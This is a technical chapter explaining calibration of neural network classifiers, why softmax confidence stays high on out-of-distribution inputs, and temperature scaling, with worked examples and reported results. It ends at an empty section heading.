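# Calibrating Neural Network Confidence with Auxiliary Outlier Data

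## Confidence, calibration and inputs from outside the training data

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. It gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

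A network's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is correct on inputs unlike its training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including automobiles and trucks. A network trained on it will assign a picture of a house number to one of the ten, because it has no "none of these" option, and its confidence may well be high. One family of remedies uses outliers, which are inputs from a source other than the training data. Unless noted, they belong to none of the training classes. Researchers collect outliers in advance and use them to lower the network's confidence where it should be low. Some methods fit one extra number and leave the network unchanged. Others retrain the network's weights on the outliers, or use the outliers to set the spread of a probability distribution over the weights.

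### From raw scores to a confidence

For each input, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose three classes get logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Doubling every logit keeps the same prediction but raises the confidence to 0.98. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, which raises or lowers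 the network's confidence without changing its predictions.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one labelled example, this loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when $p_y$ is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. With unlimited data, the loss reaches its minimum only when the probabilities equal the true frequencies of the labels, so in theory cross-entropy training should produce a calibrated classifier.

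A large network can learn to classify almost all of its training set correctly. After that, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the training loss can keep falling only if the network assigns probabilities closer to 1 to those correct answers. They tracked this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on them rose because its probabilities got worse. Its confidence ended up differing from its accuracy by about 12.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 points for a five-layer network of a 1990s design.

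Everything described so far involved images like those in the training data. The cross-entropy loss is a sum over training examples, each labeled with one of the network's classes, so it has no term for images of anything else.

### What calibration requires

Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$ between 0 and 1, the chance of a correct answer is also $p$:

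$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The probability on the left is over a joint distribution of inputs and labels. Calibration therefore depends on both the network and that distribution, which causes most of the trouble with outliers. If the distribution changes, a network can go from perfectly calibrated to badly miscalibrated without any change to its weights.

The definition concerns only the predicted class, but a physician may also care about the second most likely disease. A stricter version requires the whole vector of probabilities to match the true class frequencies. Calibration also does not require the classifier to be accurate. If two classes are equally common, a program that ignores its input and always returns 50/50 is perfectly calibrated.

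### Measuring the error

Nobody can check the definition directly on a finite test set, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround sorts the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ one compares the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

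$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins. According to the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), papers still usually report ECE, which is a fairly crude measure.

Much of the crudeness comes from the bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that confidences cluster near 1, so one or two bins typically supply most of the total. Within a bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out. Narrower bins reduce this cancelling but hold fewer predictions, so chance affects the result more. If a bin holds 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier, all with confidence 0.95, chance alone produces an average gap of about 1.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

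This probably explains why the literature disagrees about whether ECE is too high or too low. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) treats it as common knowledge that binning understates the error, while *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) says that ECE tends to overstate it. Both happen, because grouping unlike predictions in one bin hides error and small samples inflate the estimate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can consistently estimate the squared version of the error without assumptions about the data.

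ECE also uses only the top probability and pools all the predicted classes. For example, a classifier might answer "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, always with confidence 0.6. If its "cat" answers are always right and its "dog" answers are right one time in five, overall accuracy is 60% and ECE is zero, even though the confidence for each class is off by 40 points. Real networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Nixon and colleagues corrected a CIFAR-10 network by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The corrected network had an ECE of 0.7 points, but its error was 2.1 points when computed class by class. They also found that the ranking of correction methods changed with the choice of measure, so small differences in ECE between two methods deserve little weight.

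Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If 90% of predictions fall in bins with a 2-point gap and 10% in bins with a 20-point gap, ECE is 3.8 points and RMS error is 6.6. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used RMS error and introduced Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give near-uniform probabilities on outliers. The paper used bins of roughly 100 predictions each, so the crowded region near 1 gets many bins. It also reports a mean absolute (MAD) version, which is ECE with those bins. Like ECE, RMS error depends on binning and uses only the top class.

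The Brier score needs no bins and uses every class. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$ on example $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The score runs from 0 (best) to 2. Its drawback is that accuracy gets mixed in. Take all the inputs that receive the same vector of probabilities $f$, and let $C$ be the true class frequencies among them. From the general decomposition that Berta and colleagues use, the expected Brier score splits into

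$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f - C\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \|C\|^2\right].$$

The left-hand term is a calibration error. The right-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain if the probabilities were perfectly corrected, and it shrinks as the classifier gets better at distinguishing the classes. For the program that always returns 50/50, the calibration term is zero, but the score is still 0.5. A lower Brier score can therefore mean better calibration, better classification, or both. For this reason, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report both ECE and Brier score in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

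Berta and colleagues use the same decomposition to estimate calibration error without bins. They fit the best correction they can find to a network's probabilities, apply it to held-out examples and measure how much the loss drops. This drop is their estimate, and on average it is no larger than the true calibration error.

Detection is a separate matter from calibration, and it has its own measures:

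- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a lower confidence than a random familiar input, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect.
- The false positive rate at a fixed detection rate, such as FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of familiar inputs flagged as outliers when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it as the share of outliers accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The two rates are not interchangeable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

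AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A network that gave 0.99 to every familiar input and 0.98 to every outlier would score 100%, even though the predictions it made with 0.98 confidence would all be wrong.

### New looks and new classes

An input can be unfamiliar because it looks different from the training data but still belongs to one of the model's classes, which is called covariate shift, or because it belongs to an unknown class, which is called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates each with an example. A vision system used at night undergoes covariate shift because familiar categories appear under unfamiliar lighting. A system shown a bicycle when "bicycle" is not one of its classes undergoes semantic shift.

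The right confidence differs between the night scene and the bicycle. If accuracy falls from 95% by day to 70% by night, the right average confidence at night is 70%. For the bicycle, no answer on the list can be right. A correction that lowers confidence on every unfamiliar input may suit the bicycle but lower it too much for the night scene.

Authors use "out-of-distribution" for inputs from unknown classes, for covariate-shifted inputs from known classes, or for both. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) uses it for both. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a good system should still classify them while flagging the unknown classes. A claim about "calibration on out-of-distribution data" therefore means little unless the reader knows which meaning is intended.

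The term "covariate shift" has a strict and a loose sense. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it only when the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. Kim and Kwon require only that the classes stay the same. Most real cases fit the loose sense better. For example, in the retinal photographs that Roschewitz and colleagues tested, the cameras, the patients and the share of people with each grade of disease all changed together.

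It can also be unclear whether an input belongs to a new class or is an unfamiliar example of a known one. For example, researchers routinely use CIFAR-100 images as outliers for CIFAR-10 networks, but CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class and CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class. By convention, a CIFAR-10 network that labels a pickup a truck has made a mistake, though most people would accept the label.

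### Four sets of data

Experiments with outlier tuning use four datasets, and their results are trustworthy only to the extent that those datasets are kept separate. The CIFAR-10 calibration experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues illustrates the role of each one.

| Set | Purpose | In the CIFAR-10 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fits the network's weights | 45,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images |
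| Calibration set | Fits calibration parameters, such as the temperature, after training | 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images held out of training |
| Auxiliary outlier set | Supplies outliers for tuning | Web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, minus any that appear in CIFAR |
| Test set | Measures the result | Unused CIFAR-10 images, plus outliers from other sources |

Guo and colleagues used no auxiliary set and assumed that the training, calibration and test data all came from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a low error on the calibration set is good evidence of a low error in use, but the assumption fails when the inputs include outliers.

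Keeping the auxiliary outliers separate from the test outliers matters most here. A network tuned and tested on textures may only have learned to recognise textures, whereas the outliers it encounters in use will come from sources that nobody thought to collect. Hendrycks and colleagues specify that the two sets be disjoint. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the original method as allowing partial overlap, which does not match the 2018 paper. The 2026 paper's own protocol is stricter than either, requiring distant auxiliary outliers when the test outliers are close to the familiar data, and close ones when the test outliers are distant.

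### Every answer on an outlier counts as wrong

Computing a calibration error on a test set that contains outliers requires deciding whether the network's answers on them are right. Hendrycks and colleagues count every such answer as wrong, since the true label is not among the possible outputs. Kim and Kwon conclude from this that lower confidence on unknown classes means better calibration, which makes zero the ideal confidence on an outlier.

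A softmax cannot reach zero confidence, the calibrated value for outliers. Its $K$ probabilities sum to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$. This minimum is 0.50 for two classes and 0.10 for ten. Even a two-class network that assigns both classes equal probability is therefore overconfident by 50 percentage points on every outlier. With a thousand classes, the minimum is 0.001, which is negligible.

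Hendrycks and colleagues tried a simple repair, which stretches the confidence so that the floor lands on zero:

$$p' = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

On CIFAR-10, with test data that included outliers, this reduced the RMS error of a temperature-scaled network from 19.4 to 17.8 points. The formula also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. For example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.944 with ten classes and 0.90 with two. A two-class network that was correct on 95% of such inputs would therefore be underconfident by 5 points.

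The Brier score needs a convention for outliers, because an outlier has no true class to set to 1. The target can be, for example, zero for every class or $1/K$ for every class. On any given outlier, the two resulting scores differ by exactly $1/K$ whatever the network's output, so both are lowest for a uniform output and rank competing methods identically.

### The same network on different mixes

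A network that assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 1,000 familiar images and classifies 950 of them correctly has an ECE of zero. If 1,000 outliers are added and the network assigns 0.95 to each of these too, all 2,000 predictions fall into the same bin, but still only 950 are correct. Although the network has not changed, its accuracy at that confidence drops to 47.5% and its calibration error rises to 47.5 points.

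The error depends on how many outliers the tester chose to add. If outliers make up a fraction $q$ of the test set, accuracy is $0.95(1-q)$ and the error is $0.95q$. The table gives the ECE in points for this network and for two others that classify the familiar images equally well.

| Outliers in the test set | 0.95 on everything | 0.475 on everything | 0.95 on familiar images, 0.10 on outliers |
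|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.5 | 0 |
| One in six | 15.8 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| Half | 47.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| All | 95.0 | 47.5 | 10.0 |

The middle network's calibration score is misleading. On an even mix of familiar images and outliers, its calibration error is zero, lower than that of the network on the right, which does as well on outliers as a ten-class softmax can. But the middle network is 47.5 points underconfident on every familiar image and 47.5 points overconfident on every outlier, and the two errors cancel inside the bin. Its AUROC would be 50%, so its confidence separates familiar images from outliers no better than chance. A calibration figure therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the mix of test data, and a figure from a mixed test should be reported with separate results for familiar inputs and outliers.

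Published results show the same dependence. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet to 0.54 points, measured only on familiar images. Hendrycks and colleagues applied temperature scaling to another Wide ResNet and measured a mean absolute error of 12.6 points on test data that included outliers. The networks and bins differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the outliers.

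The 2018 paper describes an even mix of familiar images and outliers. If the network is well calibrated on the familiar half, its calibration error is at least half its average confidence on the outliers, so an error of 12.6 points would put that average at 25% or less. This seems low for an untreated network. In the same paper's detection tests, such a network raised false alarms on 35% of familiar images when the threshold caught 95% of outliers. Those tests used one outlier for every five familiar images. At that ratio, an error of 12.6 points would allow an average confidence on outliers of up to about 76%, which is more plausible.

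## Why softmax confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured its confidence on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its ten classes. Its confidence averaged 0.80, lower than the 0.95 on CIFAR-10's own test images but far above 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes.

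Several causes contribute, and some are better supported than others. The best-known result, a theorem from the same paper, is the least relevant to ordinary photographs.

### No training signal away from the data

The cross-entropy loss has no term for outliers, so it does not directly constrain a network's output on them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) offered a geometric explanation for high confidence on such inputs as their leading hypothesis, but did not test it directly. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into class regions, and the region for "starfish" can be much larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image in that region and far from any boundary may get high confidence even if it looks nothing like a starfish.

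Hein and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one that also saw noise images, with an extra loss term that pushed its probabilities on them towards uniform. Both networks misclassified 8.87% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but average confidence on noise was 0.825 for the ordinary network and 0.100 for the other. Networks can therefore do equally well on familiar images with very different confidence on noise, so the familiar images do not determine a network's confidence on noise.

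That explains why confidence on an outlier could be almost anything. It does not explain why it is usually high.

### Softmax keeps only the differences between logits

Softmax confidence is low only when the leading logits are nearly equal. If one of ten logits exceeds the other nine, which are all equal, by a margin $g$, the confidence is $1/(1+9e^{-g})$. This is 0.69 when $g = 3$ and 0.94 when $g = 5$, and it stays below 0.2 only when $g$ is under about 0.8. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blamed the exponential because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. Unless training has evened out the logits on outliers, one class will often lead by enough to produce high confidence.

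The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 1. Applying a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit instead would score each class independently, giving the top class 0.002 with the negative logits and 0.98 with the positive ones. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of outlier detection for plant diseases, tries five independent sigmoids in place of a softmax, so that the probabilities of the known classes need not sum to 1.

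The lost information can be written down exactly. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, then

$$\log(\text{confidence}) = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} = -\log \sum_{j} e^{z_j - z_{\max}}.$$

The quantity $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, known up to its sign as the energy score, rises and falls with the level of the logits. As *VOLTA* (2026) notes, the log of the confidence is a special case of this score in which the largest logit is first subtracted from all of them, which removes the level.

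The overall level of the logits may not be worth keeping. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so ordinary training does nothing directly to make the level meaningful. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They ran eight pretrained classifiers on 655 photographs that show none of the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. For each score, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted how many outliers also passed.

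Using the largest raw logit instead of softmax confidence cut the share of accepted outliers by 2.7 to 8.6 points for seven of the eight networks. For the oldest design, ResNet-50, the share rose by 1.2 points. AUROC improved for only three networks, got worse for four and stayed the same for one. The level of the logits seems to carry some information, though not reliably, and the networks still accepted at least 67% of the outliers. Discarding that level is a real defect of softmax confidence, but probably not the main one on these images.

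### Larger logits keep lowering the loss

Suppose a network classifies a two-class training example correctly with a logit gap of 2. Its loss on that example is $\log(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.127. Tripling all the logits cuts the loss to 0.0025. Multiplying the logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every correctly classified example. If the network gets all its training examples right, larger logits always reduce the loss, so training keeps increasing them unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping, prevents it.

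The last layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of features by one weight vector per class. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) worked out the best arrangement of these feature vectors in an idealised setting. Each class forms one tight cluster, and the clusters are evenly spread and as far from the origin as the regularisation allows.

Outliers go through the same enlarged weights. Suppose an outlier has a logit gap of 1 between two classes, and hence a confidence of 0.73. If training had made the last layer three times as large, the same outlier would have a gap of 3 and a confidence of 0.95.

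The evidence for this cause comes mostly from familiar data, where Guo and colleagues saw test probabilities get worse late in training. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4 points, mainly because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8 points. The newer models had heavier pretraining and regularisation, which may have kept their logits small, but the comparison does not isolate either factor. Still, a training recipe can reverse the tendency of logits to grow.

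### The theorem about ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers consist of weighted sums with ReLUs between them. For as long as the same units stay on and the same units stay off, such a network is simply an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of logits and $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. With finitely many units there are finitely many on-off patterns. The network therefore cuts the input space into finitely many regions, each convex and each with its own $V$ and $a$. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this property.

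Hein and colleagues proved that if no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. They proved this by following the ray from the origin through $x$.

The ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, so the ray visits each region at most once, and it runs out of new ones after finitely many crossings. From then on a single affine map gives all the logits. The gap between class $k$ and class $j$ is

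$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Because no two rows are identical, ties for the largest value occur only in a set of directions with zero volume. Outside that set, the gap between $k$ and every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the constants $a_k - a_j$ stay put. The confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\text{gap}_j}},$$

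and it tends to 1 because every term in the sum tends to zero.

The condition on the rows matters because if the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between them would stay constant and the confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, except where the output is constant anyway. If they did occur in one region, the theorem would fail only for rays that end in that region. Hein and colleagues knew of no way to enforce identical rows during training.

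Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the two logits are $x$ and $-x$. At distance $a$ from the origin, the logits differ by $2a$ and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2a})$. If all the training examples lie at 1 and −1, the network's confidence on them is 0.881. At a distance of 10, far from any training example, its confidence is within about two billionths of 1.

Temperature scaling does not help here. Dividing the logits by 5 changes the gap to $2a/5$, so the network reaches the same extreme confidence at a distance of 50 instead of 10. The remote point still gets a higher confidence than the training examples at any temperature, so refusing to answer below a confidence threshold also fails. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show this failure of temperature scaling on a toy dataset and prove that a Gaussian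 distribution over the weights can keep a two-class network's confidence below 1 far from the training data.

### Radial-basis networks behave differently

In a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are too, and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$.

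To match the earlier example, we give the first class a bump at 1 and the second a bump at −1, each of height 2, with $\gamma = 1$. The table compares the two networks.

| Input $x$ | Confidence with logits $x$ and $-x$ | Confidence of the RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training example) | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.500 |

Hein and colleagues also give a distance at which the effect is certain to have set in. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches

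$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right).$$

In the example, $A$ is 4, so the confidence is within 0.01 of one half at any point more than 2.3 units from both training examples.

ReLU and RBF networks both use a softmax, yet an RBF network's confidence falls to $1/K$ far from the training data, even when it is trained with cross-entropy. Softmax and cross-entropy are therefore not enough to produce extreme confidence far away. The logits must also keep growing with distance, as a ReLU network's do. Hein and colleagues described getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. A drawback of falling back to $1/K$ with distance is that a familiar object in strange lighting may also be far from every training image and so receive low confidence.

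### Photographs do not lie far out on a ray

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A ray from the origin soon leaves that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

They measured how far out the effect begins by multiplying the pixel values of uniform noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of it. The theorem does not explain that result, because clipping moves an input off the ray.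 The clipped images are also unusual, since a multiplier of 8.1 leaves nearly nine in ten pixel values at the maximum.

Networks tend to respond to photographs of unfamiliar objects in the opposite way to magnified photographs of familiar ones. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images and drawings of ImageNet objects. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the features in the later layers tended to shrink. The network's constant terms then dominated the output, which drifted towards the class frequencies in the training set, or towards uniform probabilities if the classes were equally common. Most of these inputs still belonged to known classes, and the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

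Pearce and colleagues also found that feature vectors were shorter on outliers from unrelated datasets. The length of the feature vector multiplies all the logits, so a shorter vector acts like a higher temperature. They also trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and tested it on about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence contained strokes that resembled digits. At least in this test, high confidence was associated with class-like features rather than with distance from the training data itself.

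That suggests a different explanation for errors on photographs, which Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap. Training does little to make a classifier keep information that does not help separate its classes, so the classifier may map an outlier and a familiar image to the same final-layer features. Any score computed from those features would then be the same for both images.

To estimate how much the softmax hurts outlier detection, researchers trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as outliers. A score based on the softmax probabilities reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a score based on how common the final-layer features were in the training data reached 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which can give an outlier high confidence even when its features are unusual. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap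 between the features of outliers and training data, but this remainder also includes any errors in their estimate of how common the features were. The experiment measured outlier detection and did not directly test calibration.

More recent work fits this account. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) followed each image through all the layers of a network and scored how unusual its path was. Adding this score to a strong final-layer detector lowered the false alarm rate in 131 of 152 comparisons, and the average reduction across all 152 was 4.3 points. The earlier layers evidently held some information about outliers that the final-layer score had missed.

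### Early measurements of confident errors

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, would label with high confidence. The algorithm mutates images at random and keeps any change that raises the network's confidence in some class. Using a method that favours regular patterns, they produced images that people could not recognise but that AlexNet classified with a median confidence of 88%. Mutating individual pixels gave a median of 22%, though it still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the thousand classes. Many of the regular patterns contained a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, which looks a lot like feature overlap.

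Because the algorithm searched for these fooling images, they show that confident errors exist but not that they are common. The search still works on newer designs. *SPOOF* (2025) reports comparable or higher confidence with a simpler attack on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on ordinary outliers, without searching for inputs that would produce high confidence. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Hein and colleagues.

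| Trained on | Outliers | Mean confidence | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.91 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters | 0.92 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.82 | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 0.76 | Hein and colleagues |
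| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 images | 0.73 | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.57 | Hein and colleagues |

The networks with a hundred classes look better, but their lowest possible confidence is 0.01, so they are still more than 50 percentage points too confident. Results on noise vary a good deal between papers. The MNIST network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of only 0.46 on noise, about half the figure in the table. They used smoothed noise, a different network and a penalty on large weights. One would expect such a wide spread if the training data do not determine the output on noise.

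In the same experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence on outliers, though too high, still tended to be lower than on familiar images. Using confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from scenes gave an AUROC of 95%. Softmax confidence became the standard baseline for outlier detection, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat.

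Average confidence can also hide the errors that matter most. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) plots the full confidence distribution and finds a long tail of overconfident predictions, even on clear outliers.

### Current pretrained models

Most recent work reports detection rates and does not measure calibration on outliers directly. The hardest current test is probably the one by Rozumnyi and colleagues, which uses 655 mislabeled photographs from ImageNet's own validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". Human annotators confirmed that each photograph shows something outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

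With the softmax confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the eight networks accepted between 70.5% and 85.8% of these outliers. An uninformative score would accept 95%. EVA-02, a large pretrained model, accepted the fewest outliers, and ResNet-50 accepted the most. DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters and learned its features without labels, accepted 80.2%, so size alone does not solve the problem.

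These images are unusually difficult. Someone once mistook each of them for a member of an ImageNet class, and more than half show something closely related to the class on their original label. Even with the best of 21 detection scores for each dataset, EVA-02 accepted 65% of them, compared with 17% of the outliers in NINCO, another recent benchmark. Because these images are near misses, the high acceptance rates don't show how often a model would accept arbitrary photographs.

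Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose relative to accuracy for every kind of model on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with the same classes as ImageNet. The older models became more overconfident, and their ECE grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The newer models started out underconfident, so the same shift reduced their ECE by 2.2 to 3.7 points.

However, underconfidence on familiar images does not protect against outliers. Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt underconfident in their tests, yet a ConvNeXt model accepted 78% of the outliers that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected. Correcting the underconfidence with a single temperature would sharpen all the probabilities, which would also raise the confidence on the outliers.

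## Tuning on held-out familiar data, and where it fails

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, which researchers usually choose using labelled images from the same source as the training data. The correction usually works well on new images from that source, but on unfamiliar inputs it often leaves most of the calibration error uncorrected.

### Fitting a temperature

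Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling to calibration in 2017. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way and freeze its weights.
2. Run the calibration set through the network, and store the logits and the correct labels.
3. Choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy loss on the stored examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by that $T$ before applying the softmax.

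If $z_{ij}$ is the logit of class $j$ on calibration example $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct class, the fitted temperature is

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{z_{iy_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{ij}/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows. A temperature below 1 raises it towards 1.

The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so it has no false minima. Setting the derivative to zero gives

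$$\sum_i \Big( \sum_j p_{ij}\, z_{ij} - z_{iy_i} \Big) = 0,$$

where $p_{ij}$ are the probabilities after scaling. At the best temperature, the average logit weighted by the network's own probabilities equals the average logit of the correct class. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations to find it, which took a fraction of a second.

Suppose a two-class network gives every familiar image a logit gap of 4, and so a confidence of 0.98, but only 90% of its answers are right. A confidence of 0.90 requires a gap of $\log 9$, or 2.2. The fitted temperature is therefore 4/2.2, or about 1.8.

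Temperature scaling divides all the logits of an input by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. If there are more than two classes, it can change how inputs rank by confidence, but usually not by much. When Kim and Kwon used confidence to separate CIFAR-100 images from photographs of textures, temperature scaling raised the AUROC only from 74.2% to 74.8%.

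The calibration set must be separate from the training set. A large network gets nearly all its training images right, so fitting $T$ on them would make an overconfident network even more confident.

### Results on familiar data

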